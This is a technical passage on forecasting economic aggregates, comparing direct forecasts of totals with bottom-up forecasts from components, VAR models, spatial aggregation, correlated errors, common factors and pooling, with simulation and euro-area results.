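The joint models improve steadily as the sample grows, and the VAR that includes the total starts out worse than the direct forecast. The separate models gain about 2.5% at every sample length, because they lose about as much accuracy to estimation error as the direct model does. The second and third rows can be compared more cleanly with each other than with the first, because both bottom-up forecasts use weights that are already known one quarter ahead and the first row doesn't. In that comparison, the separate models are ahead at 50 quarters and behind at 100.

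The result depends somewhat on the rule for choosing lags. With the *Schwarz criterion*, which penalizes each coefficient more heavily and so picks fewer lags, the VAR that includes the total was 1.7% worse than the direct forecast at 50 quarters, 3.2% worse at 100 and equally accurate at 250. In a second set of artificial data, which imitated economic growth in the United States, Canada and Mexico, the separate models' forecasts one quarter ahead matched the direct forecast or beat it by at most about 1.3%.

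The first samples of real growth figures for those three countries had only 40 quarters. In forecasts one quarter ahead from 1995 to 2007, with the Akaike criterion, the two joint methods had RMSEs 3.6% and 5.0% higher than the direct forecast's, while the separate models' RMSE was 4.2% lower. When Brüggemann and Lütkepohl extended the test through the recession to 2010, the separate models lost their lead and the joint models fell further behind, with RMSEs about 8% above the direct forecast's. On the real money data from 1992 to 2007, the separate models beat the direct forecast by 7% and the joint models matched it.

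### How many components to add

A forecaster can include only some of the components. Lütkepohl tested this in 2010 by putting the total into a VAR with one component, then two, and so on. He didn't add up forecasts from separate models, so his results bear only on the size of a joint model.

His artificial data had five independent components, each an autoregression with one lag and shocks of variance 1. Their weights varied slightly from period to period, with the first component at about a third of the total and the others at about a sixth each. He compared three sets of coefficients:

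| Design | Coefficients of the five components |
|---|---|
| Alike | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Mixed | 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Very different | 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

For each design, he generated 5,000 samples, fitted models with one to four lags, and compared their forecasts one and six periods ahead with those of an autoregression of the total with the same number of lags. He used 100 observations for every design and repeated the first with 250.

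When the components were alike, including them could not improve the forecast, and each added component or lag raised the RMSE. The increases were much smaller with 250 observations. A model of the total and all five components has 7 coefficients per equation with one lag and 25 with four, while the direct model has 2 and 5. At 100 observations, the k/T rule implies that the larger model's RMSE is about 2.4% higher than the direct model's with one lag and 9% higher with four. At 250 observations, it is about 1% and 4% higher.

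In the mixed design, with 100 observations and one lag, the best one-step forecast came from the total plus two components. Larger models still beat the direct forecast, but by less. The same rule explains this. The table takes the weights as fixed and sets the error variance of a perfect joint model to 1:

| Model, one lag, 100 observations | Coefficients per equation | Error variance, known coefficients | Error variance, estimated |
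|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 2 | 1.130 | 1.152 |
| Total and 1 component | 3 | 1.033 | 1.064 |
| Total and 2 components | 4 | 1.003 | 1.043 |
| Total and 3 components | 5 | 1.001 | 1.051 |
| Total and 4 components | 6 | 1.000 | 1.060 |
| Total and 5 components | 7 | 1.000 | 1.070 |

The first component is the largest and most persistent, and knowing its past removes three quarters of the direct model's loss. The second removes most of the rest. The remaining three have nearly the same dynamics, so once the first two are known, the total's past contains almost everything useful about the other three. Each of these that the forecaster adds still increases the error variance by another 1%.

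With more lags or a longer horizon, a single component was best. With four lags, every model with more than one component was less accurate than the direct forecast. The simple rule is too lenient here, since it predicts that the model with two components and four lags will have about 3% lower error variance than the direct one. That model has 13 coefficients per equation, estimated from 100 observations.

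The very different components gave much larger gains. One step ahead, even a VAR of the total and all five components with four lags beat the direct forecast, though including only two components worked best at that lag length. With fewer lags, including more components helped. Six steps ahead, the gains were small except with very few lags.

Lütkepohl also let the Akaike and Schwarz criteria choose the number of lags for one-step forecasts. In the first two designs, this did about as well as using the single lag that the data had. In the third, it lost much of the gain but still did better than using four lags. He suggests the Schwarz criterion when data are short, because small models did well throughout.

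### Euro-area unemployment and inflation

With real data, forecasters have to estimate the coefficients and choose the number of lags. Lütkepohl used monthly unemployment rates from January 1995 to December 2008 for the euro area and ten of its members. He estimated the models on the first 120 months and forecast the next year, then repeated this with one more month of data each time, including the choice of lags. The RMSEs below are divided by the direct forecast's RMSE and come from models whose lags he chose with the Schwarz criterion. A *factor* is a weighted average of all ten national series, with weights chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible.

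| Added to the euro-area rate | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Germany, France, Spain | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Germany, France, Italy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Germany, France, Spain, Italy | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| One factor | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Two factors | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.53 |

Adding one well-chosen country to the model improved forecasts about as much as adding a factor that summarized all ten. Adding a fourth country turned the gain in accuracy into a loss, and adding a second factor did even more harm. Dropping insignificant coefficients one at a time partly fixed the four-country model, cutting its RMSE at six months from 1.16 to 0.80, but it made forecasts worse at every horizon in the two-variable model of the total and Germany.

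The gain of a third at twelve months is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from only 37 forecasts, all from 2005 to 2008, and most of them overlap. A single trend in German unemployment over those years could have produced the gain.

For inflation the gains were small. Lütkepohl first used member countries' inflation rates alongside the euro-area rate. One month ahead, the best model, which combined the total with one factor, had an RMSE 7.7% below the benchmark's. An autoregression of the total alone was also 7.7% below once he removed its insignificant lags, so most of the apparent gain from national detail was available from a better choice of lags in the direct model.

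When the parts were price categories instead of countries, a model that included the total, food, industrial goods and energy was 6% better than the benchmark one month ahead, again with the Akaike criterion. The direct model with the same criterion was 4% better. Adding services reduced the gain to 3% and made the twelve-month forecast 21% worse than the benchmark. At twelve months, the best model was again a small one, with the total, one factor and few lags, and its RMSE was 5% below the benchmark's.

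### Regions that influence their neighbours

The number of coefficients need not grow with the number of components if the forecaster knows something about how the components are connected. Giacomini and Granger (2002), in *Aggregation of Space-Time Processes*, studied regions that influence their neighbours, for example when a national total is the sum of regional output. In their model, region i follows

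x_it = φx_{i,t−1} + ψ × (average of the neighbours' values at t − 1) + ε_it

The coefficient φ measures how strongly a region's own past affects it, and ψ how strongly its neighbours' past does, with both the same for every region. With N regions, an unrestricted VAR with one lag estimates N coefficients in each region's equation, one for each region's past, or N² in all. The neighbour model estimates two for the whole country, from N × T observations.

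For the unrestricted VAR, with shocks of variance σ² in each region, Giacomini and Granger showed that the error variance of the forecast total is approximately

Nσ² + N²σ²/T = Nσ²(1 + N/T)

which is the k/T rule with N coefficients per equation and no constant. The estimation part grows with the square of the number of regions, and the noise only in proportion to it. They found that forecasts improved when they restricted the VAR to the neighbour model, and that separate models for each region, which ignore the links, gave "highly inaccurate forecasts" even when the links were weak.

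Their largest grid had 16 regions. Arbia, Bee and Espa, in *Aggregation of regional economic time series with different spatial correlation structures*, extended the simulations to 64. They generated 300 periods of data, used 200 for estimation and 100 for testing, and repeated this 500 times for each setting. The table shows how often each method had the lowest error when φ was 0.1:

| Method | Weak links (ψ = 0.1), 4 regions | Weak links, 49 regions | Strong links (ψ = 0.8), 4 regions | Strong links, 49 regions |
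|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| Separate model for each region | 13.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unrestricted VAR | 20.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| VAR without insignificant coefficients | 15.0% | 4.0% | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| Neighbour model | 36.4% | 70.0% | 44.4% | 82.4% |

The unrestricted VAR falls from second place to almost no wins as regions are added, even though its form is correct at every size. Removing its insignificant coefficients helps only a little. The neighbour model wins most often everywhere, but the simulated data followed exactly this model and the list of neighbours was known, an advantage few forecasters have. The table also qualifies the claim about weak links. Separate models, which ignore the links, did very badly only when the links were strong. With ψ at 0.1 and four regions, they won almost as often as the direct forecast, and Arbia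 and colleagues found that the unrestricted VAR tended to do worst when links were weak.

Giacomini and Granger also identified a case, which they call *poolability*, in which forecasting the total directly works better. A one-point rise must add the same amount to next period's total whichever region it happens in. This is the condition for equal forecasts with known models, applied to regions. Four regions in a two-by-two square satisfy it, since each has two neighbours and every region has the same influence. The total then follows an autoregression with the single coefficient φ + ψ. The direct forecast therefore loses no information by using only the total's past, and it estimates one coefficient where the VAR estimates four per equation.

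In a three-by-three square the condition fails, because the centre has four neighbours and a corner has two. It nearly holds when φ is 0.45 and ψ is 0.1, since a one-point rise in a corner adds 0.52 to the next total and the same rise in the centre adds 0.58. If ψ is 0.45 instead, the corner adds 0.75 and the centre adds 1.05.

In the simulations by Arbia and colleagues, poolability brought the direct forecast no visible advantage. The methods ranked about the same on the two-by-two square as on the larger grids. One reason is that the neighbour model, when it is correct, has more observations per coefficient than the direct model, with 800 for its two coefficients against 200 for the direct model's one. The direct forecast's advantage is over the unrestricted VAR.

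When poolability only nearly holds, merging regions seems to lose little accuracy in most cases. In *Spatial Aggregation of STAR(11) Models*, Gehman and Wei simulated 16 regions in a four-by-four square, for which the poolability condition is false, and merged them into eight, four, two or one. They fitted the neighbour model to both the original and the merged data and compared the two models' forecasts of the merged series. Using the merged data usually raised the mean squared error by about 1% or less, and the merged model was more accurate in roughly 30 to 45% of the runs. When ψ was 0.8, the increase in error ranged from 3% to more than 5%. Because both models had so few coefficients, these increases come almost entirely from the information lost in merging.

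A VAR of 16 regions with one lag and no constant has 16 coefficients per equation, while an autoregression of the total has one. By the break-even formula, the VAR needs about 1,500 periods to overtake the direct forecast if the direct forecast loses 1%, and about 300 if it loses 5%. In monthly data, that is 125 years and 25 years.

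## When errors in the parts cancel and when they add up

If the errors in the parts are independent, they partly cancel in the total. But real parts often respond to the same events, and then their errors can add up.

### The variance of a sum

Suppose a forecaster adds up N component forecasts. Each error averages zero and has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two components have correlation r. The square of the summed error contains N squared errors, which average s² each, and N(N − 1) products of two different errors, which average rs² each. The variance of the summed error is therefore

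Ns² + N(N − 1)rs² = Ns²(1 + (N − 1)r)

A shared bias behaves differently. If every component forecast misses by the same amount b in the same direction, the sum misses by Nb. For 20 components with s = 0.01:

| Errors of the 20 components | RMSE of the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.045 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between any two | 0.116 |
| Correlation of 1 | 0.200 |
| A shared bias of 0.005 and no random error | 0.100 |
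| A shared bias of 0.005 plus independent random errors | 0.110 |

The bias is half the size of the random error. It raises the RMSE of a single component from 0.0100 to 0.0112, which few forecasters would notice, but it more than doubles the RMSE of the total. The bias in the total grows in proportion to N, while the random part of the total's error grows with the square root of N if the errors are independent. If the correlation r between the errors is positive, the random part also grows roughly in proportion to N when N is large.

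When the total is an average, its error variance is the variance for a sum divided by N², or s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, which approaches rs² as N grows. With r = 0.3, the RMSE of the average stays above about 55% of a single component's, however many components there are.

Errors in the parts also cancel less when a few parts have large weights. Kim (2022), who studies how shocks to single firms can move a whole economy, explains that shocks may not average out if they are correlated or if a few firms are very large. The euro area's price index has a similar problem with size, because services make up 46.8% of it. The squared weights of its five categories sum to 0.31, so if the five errors were independent and equally large, they would cancel only as well as the errors of 3.2 equally weighted categories.

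*Aggregation in Large Dynamic Panels* (Pesaran and Chudik, 2011) gives the condition for errors to average out. For each component, the paper adds up the absolute covariances of its error with every component's error, including its own variance, and then takes the largest of these sums. If no weight dominates and this largest sum grows no faster than N^α, where N is the number of components and α is below 1, the variance of the average error shrinks at least as fast as N^(α−1). When each error is correlated with only a fixed number of others, as with regions that affect only their neighbours, α is 0 and quadrupling the number of components cuts the variance to a quarter. With α = 0.5, quadrupling it cuts the variance to a half. If every error is correlated with every other, α is 1 and adding components need not reduce the variance.

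Correlated errors are a reason to forecast the total directly only when the component models have left out something that a model of the total would have captured. If an oil shock that nobody could foresee raises several price categories at once, the direct forecast misses it too. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how often component models have such gaps.

### The case for equations of the total

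The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil started the discussion in 1954 by analyzing what an equation for a total measures. Suppose two firms invest in proportion to last year's sales, the first with a coefficient of 0.2 and the second with 0.6. A regression of total investment on total sales gives an average of the two coefficients, weighted by each firm's share of a typical movement in total sales. If three quarters comes from the first firm, the coefficient is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. In a year when all the growth comes from the second firm, the equation then predicts only half of the extra investment. This error is called *aggregation bias*, and it gets worse with several predictors, because the total's coefficient on sales can also reflect the firms' responses to the other predictors.

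In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued that aggregation can also reduce error. Economists rarely know enough about single firms to specify each firm's equation correctly, and adding the firms up can remove some of the resulting errors. They presented two cases in which the equation for the total explained it better than the component equations did, which contradicted one of Theil's theorems.

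Suppose twenty firms each raise investment by €0.10 for every extra euro of their own sales last year. They also raise it by €0.20 for every extra euro of average sales in the industry, because good industry sales make everyone more optimistic. An economist who doesn't know about the second effect regresses each firm's investment on its own sales. If the sales of any two firms have a correlation of 0.1, each regression gives a coefficient of about 0.13, since a single firm's sales are only weakly related to the industry average. When every firm's sales rise by one euro, the summed forecasts predict €2.58 of extra investment, but the firms invest €6 more. Regressing total investment on total sales gives the correct coefficient, 0.3.

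Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, found a gap of this kind in the research spending of 433 American manufacturing firms. Within each of four industries, a firm's past growth explained 2% to 4% of the differences in research spending relative to output, with coefficients of 2 to 6. Across the four industry averages, growth explained 99%, with a coefficient of 107. A test found no sign that firms in different industries responded differently to growth, so Theil's bias could not explain the gap. Pakes attributes the gap to a missing variable that has the same value for every firm in an industry. Within an industry, the variable's effect is part of the regression's constant, but across industries it is mixed with the effect of growth. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it improves forecasts, because the regression across industries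 has only four points and the comparison is not over time.

Arnold Zellner replied in the 1960s in a paper now available as Zellner (2009), *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*. He called the article "brilliant and provocative" but thought its two results needed explaining and were not a reason to prefer totals. He noted that component data obviously contain more information and that Theil's results should disturb anyone who relies only on equations for totals. Robert Solow had called the belief in disaggregation one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices", though he too wanted more evidence.

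The two positions are compatible, because Grunfeld and Griliches's argument applies to component equations that omit something important. The economist in the example could fix those equations by adding the industry's average sales to each one, and the total equation would then lose its advantage. But the economist would first have to suspect that something was missing, which the total equation doesn't require.

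An equation for a total often has a much higher R², the share of variation it explains, than the equations for its parts, even when neither kind omits anything, so comparing their R² can mislead. Suppose sales explain 10% of the variation in investment at each of 20 firms, with the same coefficient everywhere. Suppose also that the firms' sales have a correlation of 0.3 and the unexplained parts of their investment are independent. The variance of total sales is then 6.7 times what it would be if the firms' sales were independent, while the unexplained parts of investment partly cancel. The R² for the total is therefore 43%. Adding up the forecasts for the 20 firms also explains 43% of the variation in total investment, so a fair comparison of the two methods has to use their errors in forecasting the total.

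Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, trace this "synchronization" effect to Grunfeld and Griliches and show that it also makes coefficients easier to estimate from totals. In the example, the coefficient variance is 6.7 times smaller in a regression on the total than in a regression on one firm's data, and it would be 20 times smaller if the data of all 20 firms were pooled. They warn that adding up is an unattractive way to estimate coefficients when nearly all the firm data are available.

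### A criterion for choosing

Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, turned the argument into a rule that forecasters can apply. They generalized Grunfeld and Griliches's comparison to allow for errors that are correlated across component equations and for different restrictions on each equation. The forecaster estimates the variance of each component equation's error and the covariance of every pair of errors, corrects these estimates for the number of estimated coefficients, and adds them up. If the sum is smaller than the error variance of the equation for the total, the rule favors forecasting with the component equations.

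Covariances between the components' errors can reverse the choice. Suppose two component equations each have an error variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6, and the equation for the total has an error variance of 2.5. Adding only the component variances gives 2, which favours the components. The variance of the summed errors also includes twice the covariance, which raises it to 3.2 and favours the total. The correction for estimated coefficients removes the bias from the measured fit, but it doesn't include the extra error of applying those coefficients to a new month, so the k/T term still has to be added when the data series is short.

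Pesaran and colleagues applied the criterion to employment in the United Kingdom, using equations for 40 industries. They also tested for *perfect aggregation*, which holds if all industries have the same coefficients or if each industry's share in the predictors stays stable over time. Either condition removes Theil's bias. They firmly rejected perfect aggregation both for the 23 manufacturing industries and for all 40. The criterion slightly favoured the total equation for manufacturing but strongly favoured the component equations for the whole economy. Finding that components behave differently therefore doesn't show which equations predict the total better. One plausible reason for the difference is that manufacturing industries resemble one another more than they resemble services or farming, so there is less to gain from modelling them separately.

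### A factor too small to notice in any one component

The industry's average sales in the investment example are a *common factor*, an influence that many components share. Granger's *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors* (1987) pointed out that such factors largely determine a total even when they are unimportant in each component, and that studies of single components may miss them.

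Take 100 components, each with variance 1, and a factor that explains 5% of the variance of each. The factor's contributions always have the same sign, so their standard deviations add up: 100 × √0.05 = 22.4, which is a variance of 500. The remaining parts are independent, so their variances add up to 100 × 0.95 = 95. The factor therefore explains 500/595, or 84%, of the variance of the sum. Its share depends on the number of components:

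| Components in the sum | Share of the total's variance due to the factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Granger considered an economy with more than 80 million households. At that scale, a factor that explains a millionth of the variation in each household's spending explains about 99% of the variation in total spending.

A careful forecaster who models one component at a time will often drop such a factor. Suppose the factor is known in advance, such as last quarter's interest rate, and there are 40 quarters of data. In a regression for one component, its expected t-statistic is about 1.5, and the usual rule keeps a variable only if its t-statistic is above 2. The forecaster would drop the factor from about 70 of the 100 equations. In a regression for the total, its expected t-statistic is about 14.5, so the forecaster would keep it.

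Now give each component a predictor of its own as well, unrelated to the others, which explains half of that component's variance. With known coefficients, the results are:

| Predictors used | Share explained of each component | RMSE of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.4 |
| Each component's own predictor | 50% | 23.3 |
| The common factor | 5% | 9.7 |
| Both | 55% | 6.7 |

The forecaster who uses the components' own predictors is far more accurate on every component than the other forecaster, but has more than twice the error on the total. An AI developer can have the same problem if its separate risk assessments each omit a cause of failure that the domains share. Using both sets of predictors is best, as the theory with known models implies.

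The factor affects the choice only if it is at least partly predictable. If nobody can foresee it, it adds the same 500 to every forecaster's error variance. Pesaran and Chudik concluded from consumer prices in Germany, France and Italy that both persistent common factors and differences between the components' dynamics are needed to explain how slowly total inflation changes. Past data can help to predict a persistent factor. The factor must also move the components mostly in the same direction. If a rise in the factor raises half the components and lowers the other half by equal amounts, its effects cancel in the total.

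### Measurement error

Common factors make the total easier to model than its parts because they remain in the sum. Measurement errors in the parts can have the same effect by cancelling out. Aigner and Goldfeld (1974) analysed this case in *Estimation and Prediction from Aggregate Data when Aggregates are Measured More Accurately* and considered it a more plausible explanation of Grunfeld and Griliches's results than a missing shared variable.

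Suppose a shop's staff sometimes book sales of one product under another. The total is right, but the two product series contain equal and opposite errors. Suppose also that true sales of the two products follow independent autoregressions with a coefficient of 0.8 and variance 1, and that the booking errors are independent from month to month, with variance 0.25. A regression of a product's recorded sales on the previous month's then gives a coefficient of 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, because part of the variation in the predictor is booking error. When the forecaster adds up the two product forecasts, the booking errors cancel, but both coefficients are still below the true 0.8. The sum of the forecasts has an error variance of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for a direct forecast of the total.

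Measurement errors favour the direct forecast when they cancel in the total, but not when the parts share them, for example if the price collectors for every category miss the same seasonal discounts.

In Pakes's analysis, measurement error and a missing shared variable can produce the same pattern of results, so a forecaster can't tell from a better fit for the total which one caused it. The difference matters because a forecaster can add a missing variable to the component equations, but changing the equations won't correct badly recorded component data.

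### Changing weights

Changes in the weights can favour either method. Suppose one component grows at 1% a year and another at 5%, and the second's weight rises steadily from 20% to 40%. The total's growth rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. A direct forecast that uses the average of past growth gives 2.2%, while a bottom-up forecast with the latest weights gives 2.6%. Gradual changes in weights therefore favour the bottom-up forecast if the components grow at different rates.

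Erratic changes in the weights favour the direct forecast, because the bottom-up forecaster has to guess them. A wrong weight causes a larger error the more the component's growth differs from that of the rest. In October 2026, energy prices in the euro area were up 21.0%, and the other categories together were up about 2.4%. If a forecaster had got energy's weight wrong by 6.5%, as much as it fell in 1999, the forecast of total inflation would have been off by about 0.11 percentage points. If energy prices had risen at the same rate as everything else, the same mistake would not have affected the forecast.

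Adding the components to the equation for the total, as Hendry and Hubrich recommend, creates a different problem, because the coefficients change whenever the components' weights do. If 90% of a component's value carries over to the next month, its coefficient in the total's equation is 0.9 times its weight. They expect changing weights to favour a model that uses only the total's own past. The weights did change in the years they studied. The weight of services rose by about 3% a year on average, and the weight of unprocessed food fell by almost 9% in one year. A bottom-up forecaster avoids these unstable coefficients, since the 0.9 stays the same and only the weight needs updating.

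Weights that change slowly are also easy to forecast. In Brüggemann and Lütkepohl's forecasts of money growth four quarters ahead, forecasting the components and weights with separate models gave the lowest error in six of eight test periods when the lags were chosen by the Akaike criterion. The gain over the direct forecast was small, at 1.8% in the 1992–2007 test period, compared with 7% one quarter ahead, when the weights were already known. The longer horizon may explain part of that difference.

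### Structural breaks

A *structural break* is a lasting change in how a series behaves. A break at the moment of forecasting doesn't change how the methods rank, but in the following months their ranking depends on how quickly each model adapts.

Sudden changes in the parts that offset one another favour the direct forecast. Suppose a shop redesigns the packaging of one product, and 100 monthly sales move to it from another product. Total sales don't change, so the direct forecast is unaffected. The bottom-up forecaster uses exponential smoothing, with a constant of 0.1 for the product that lost sales and 0.5 for the one that gained them. After the first month of new figures, the forecast for the product that lost sales is still 90 too high and the forecast for the other is 50 too low, so their sum is 40 too high. With the same smoothing constant for both products, the errors would have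 cancelled.

A break in only one component can favour the component models instead. If average monthly energy inflation rises by two points, total inflation rises by only 0.18 points, which ordinary fluctuations in the other categories can hide. A forecaster who follows the energy series can see the change sooner and adjust the energy model without changing the others.

### Checking the component forecast errors

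A forecaster who already has component forecasts can check whether their errors cancel. The errors should come from forecasts made at the same horizon, without data from the months being forecast. A model's residuals are unsuitable because they make the model look more accurate than it is.

The forecaster should first compute each component's average error. Correlations between the components' errors don't reveal a shared bias, because calculating a correlation subtracts the averages. If most of the averages have the same sign, the sum is biased, and the forecaster should look for the source, such as an assumption that all the models share.

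The next thing to check is the matrix of correlations between the component errors. Cobb (2017), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates Using Dynamic Component Grouping*, uses these correlations to decide which components to forecast together. He fits a small autoregression to each component and treats two components as similar if their recent forecast errors are strongly correlated, positively or negatively. A check for cancellation has to keep the sign of the correlation, because negatively correlated errors offset each other and positively correlated ones add up.

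The size of each error matters as well. Take the euro area's weights and suppose, for illustration, that the monthly forecast errors have these standard deviations:

| Category | Weight | Error of the category, points | Error in the total, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed food, alcohol and tobacco | 13.8% | 0.20 | 0.028 |
| Unprocessed food | 5.1% | 0.80 | 0.041 |
| Energy | 9.0% | 2.00 | 0.180 |
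| Industrial goods other than energy | 25.2% | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Services | 46.8% | 0.15 | 0.070 |

If the errors are independent, the total has an error of 0.21 points, and energy accounts for 77% of its variance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the total's error rises by 29%, to 0.27 points. With five equally important components, the same correlation would have raised it by 48%. Here a better energy model would reduce the total's error more than removing the correlations between the small categories.

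Single entries in the matrix are unreliable when the record is short. With 36 independent monthly errors, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.17, so an entry of 0.2 could easily be chance. Ten positive entries out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since independent errors would produce that only about one time in a thousand. Overlapping forecasts for longer horizons provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The pattern can also change. In Hendry and Hubrich's data, the correlation between monthly energy and services inflation changed sign when they moved the end of the sample from January 1998 to December 2001.

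Positive entries throughout the matrix suggest a common factor, such as the shocks that pushed several euro-area price categories in the same direction. The forecaster should then test whether the summed error is related to anything known when the forecast was made, such as last month's total or last month's error. If it is, the component models have left out something useful. Adding the total's past values or the suspected factor to each model may capture it, and a direct forecast may capture it with fewer coefficients. If the summed error is unrelated to anything known in advance, a direct forecast would probably miss the same shocks, so the correlations are no reason to switch. The forecaster should still state a wider margin of error, 0.27 points instead of 0.21 in this example. If the positive entries appear only within a group, such as the two food categories, one model for that group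 may be enough.

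## Methods between the two: pooling, selecting, combining and reconciling

A forecaster with short data series can use methods that fall between one model of the total and a separate model for every component. The components can share one set of coefficients, or the equation for the total can include only one or two of them. Similar components can go into one model. A forecaster who already has both the direct and the bottom-up forecast can average them or adjust them until they agree.

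### Pooling the data of all components

Suppose GDP growth in each of 20 countries depends on that country's industrial production, and there are 35 quarters of data. Separate regressions would estimate each country's effect from 35 observations, while a pooled regression would estimate one shared effect from all 700. If the effect is the same everywhere, pooling provides twenty times the data without introducing bias. If it differs, the shared coefficient is somewhat wrong for every country, and the resulting error is called *heterogeneity bias*.

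In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Andrii Babii and colleagues compare pooling with three alternatives. They consider N countries, each with T periods of data and p possible predictors, of which only s matter. They estimate every regression with the *LASSO*, which penalizes large coefficients and so sets most of the useless ones to zero. The error in forecasting the total has three parts:

forecast − outcome = Σ wᵢxᵢ′(bᵢ − βᵢ*) + Σ wᵢxᵢ′(βᵢ* − βᵢ) − Σ wᵢuᵢ

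For country i, xᵢ contains the predictors, βᵢ contains the true coefficients, and uᵢ is noise. βᵢ* contains the coefficients the method would give with unlimited data, and bᵢ contains the ones it gives in practice. The three sums are the estimation error, the heterogeneity bias and the irreducible error. The table shows how fast the squared estimation error shrinks, leaving out constants and assuming s is the same for every country.

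| Route | What the forecaster estimates | Bound on squared estimation error | Heterogeneity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, summed predictors | One regression of the total on the weighted sums of the countries' predictors | s² log²p / (NT) | Yes |
| Direct, country predictors | One regression of the total on every country's predictors | s² log²(pN) / T | No |
| Separate | One regression per country; add up the forecasts | s² log(pN) log p / T | No |
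| Pooled | One regression on the stacked data; add up the forecasts | s² log²p / (N²T) | Yes |

With every method, irreducible error adds a term that shrinks like 1/N. In the direct regression on summed predictors, the squared error of a coefficient shrinks like 1/T. Multiplying it by the variance of an average of N independent predictors, which is of order 1/N, gives a term of order 1/(NT). The pooled regression has NT observations instead of T, which makes this term smaller by another factor of N. With 20 countries, its bound is a twentieth of the direct regression's.

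These are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error. The proof for the separate regressions allows for the countries' estimation errors all being in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the sum, and apart from the bias caused by the LASSO penalty, the squared error is of order 1/(NT), as it is for the direct regression. The bounds also assume that the countries are independent. European economies share a business cycle, so neither the variance of the average predictor nor the noise in the total shrinks as fast as 1/N. The paper's Theorems 2.2 to 2.8 are a more reliable source for the ranking than its Remark 2.10. The inequality signs in the remark, as defined there, rank the pooled forecast below the direct one, which is the reverse of what the theorems imply.

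The pooled forecast always has a smaller estimation error than the direct forecast from summed predictors, but not necessarily a smaller heterogeneity bias. Babii and colleagues' conclusion that the pooled forecast is always more accurate therefore doesn't follow. Both forecasts apply one set of coefficients to the same summed predictors, and the direct regression picks the set that fits the total best, so with unlimited data pooling can't be more accurate. It can be less accurate, as with the twenty investing firms in Grunfeld and Griliches's argument. Pooling their data gives the same wrong coefficient as the separate regressions, while the regression on totals gives the correct one. Babii and colleagues exclude this case from their bounds by assuming that each unit's outcome depends only on its own predictors.

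### Simulations and euro-area GDP

In the simulations by Babii and colleagues, each unit's outcome depended on its own last value and on one real predictor, among 50 or 500 candidates. The slope on that predictor averaged 0.5, and they varied how much it differed between units. The table shows mean squared errors for the total as multiples of the pooled forecast's, for 20 units and 50 candidates, in the version with normal draws:

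| Standard deviation of slopes | Periods | Separate | Direct, country predictors | Direct, summed predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.57 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.64 | 1.08 | 1.51 |

The pooled forecast was more accurate than both direct forecasts in every simulated setting. It was less accurate than separate regressions when the slopes differed and the series were long enough to estimate them. With 500 candidates and 35 periods, it was still 4% more accurate than the separate regressions, even at the largest spread. The simulated units were independent, which favours pooling.

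Real data gave a less orderly result. Babii and colleagues estimated euro-area GDP growth for the current quarter, before its publication, from 64 economic series and news indicators for 19 countries. They weighted the countries' figures by regressing past euro-area growth on past national growth. The RMSEs below are multiples of the RMSE of a direct model that uses only euro-area data:

| Method | 2016–2019, 2 months ahead | 2016–2019, end of quarter | 2016–2022, 2 months ahead | 2016–2022, end of quarter |
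|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with country predictors added | 1.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| Pooled, 19 countries | 1.64 | 2.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Pooled, but each country keeps its own coefficients on past growth | 1.68 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Separate, 19 countries | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Pooled, four largest countries only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Pooling all 19 countries did much worse than the direct model before the pandemic but much better over the full period. The full-period result depends almost entirely on the pandemic quarters. The direct model's end-of-quarter RMSE was 0.18 points over the 16 quarters to 2019 and 3.37 points over all 28, so the twelve quarters from 2020 account for more than 99.8% of its squared error. In those quarters a huge shock hit every country at once, so estimating the common response quickly mattered more than allowing for differences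 between countries.

Pooling the four largest economies beat the direct model in both periods. That fits heterogeneity bias, since France, Germany, Italy and Spain probably resemble one another more than all 19 countries do. Separate regressions had the best record in normal times, and with these weights they did worse than the direct model only at the one-month horizon over the full period.

### Partial pooling

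A forecaster can also pull each component's coefficient only part of the way towards the average. Let v be the sampling variance of a component's own estimate, and τ² the variance of the true coefficients across components. The best mixture is

λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × average, with λ = τ² / (τ² + v)

The estimate moves most of the way to the average when there is little data, because v is large, and mostly stays where it is when the components really differ, because τ² is large. Subtracting v from the variance of the estimates across components gives an estimate of τ².

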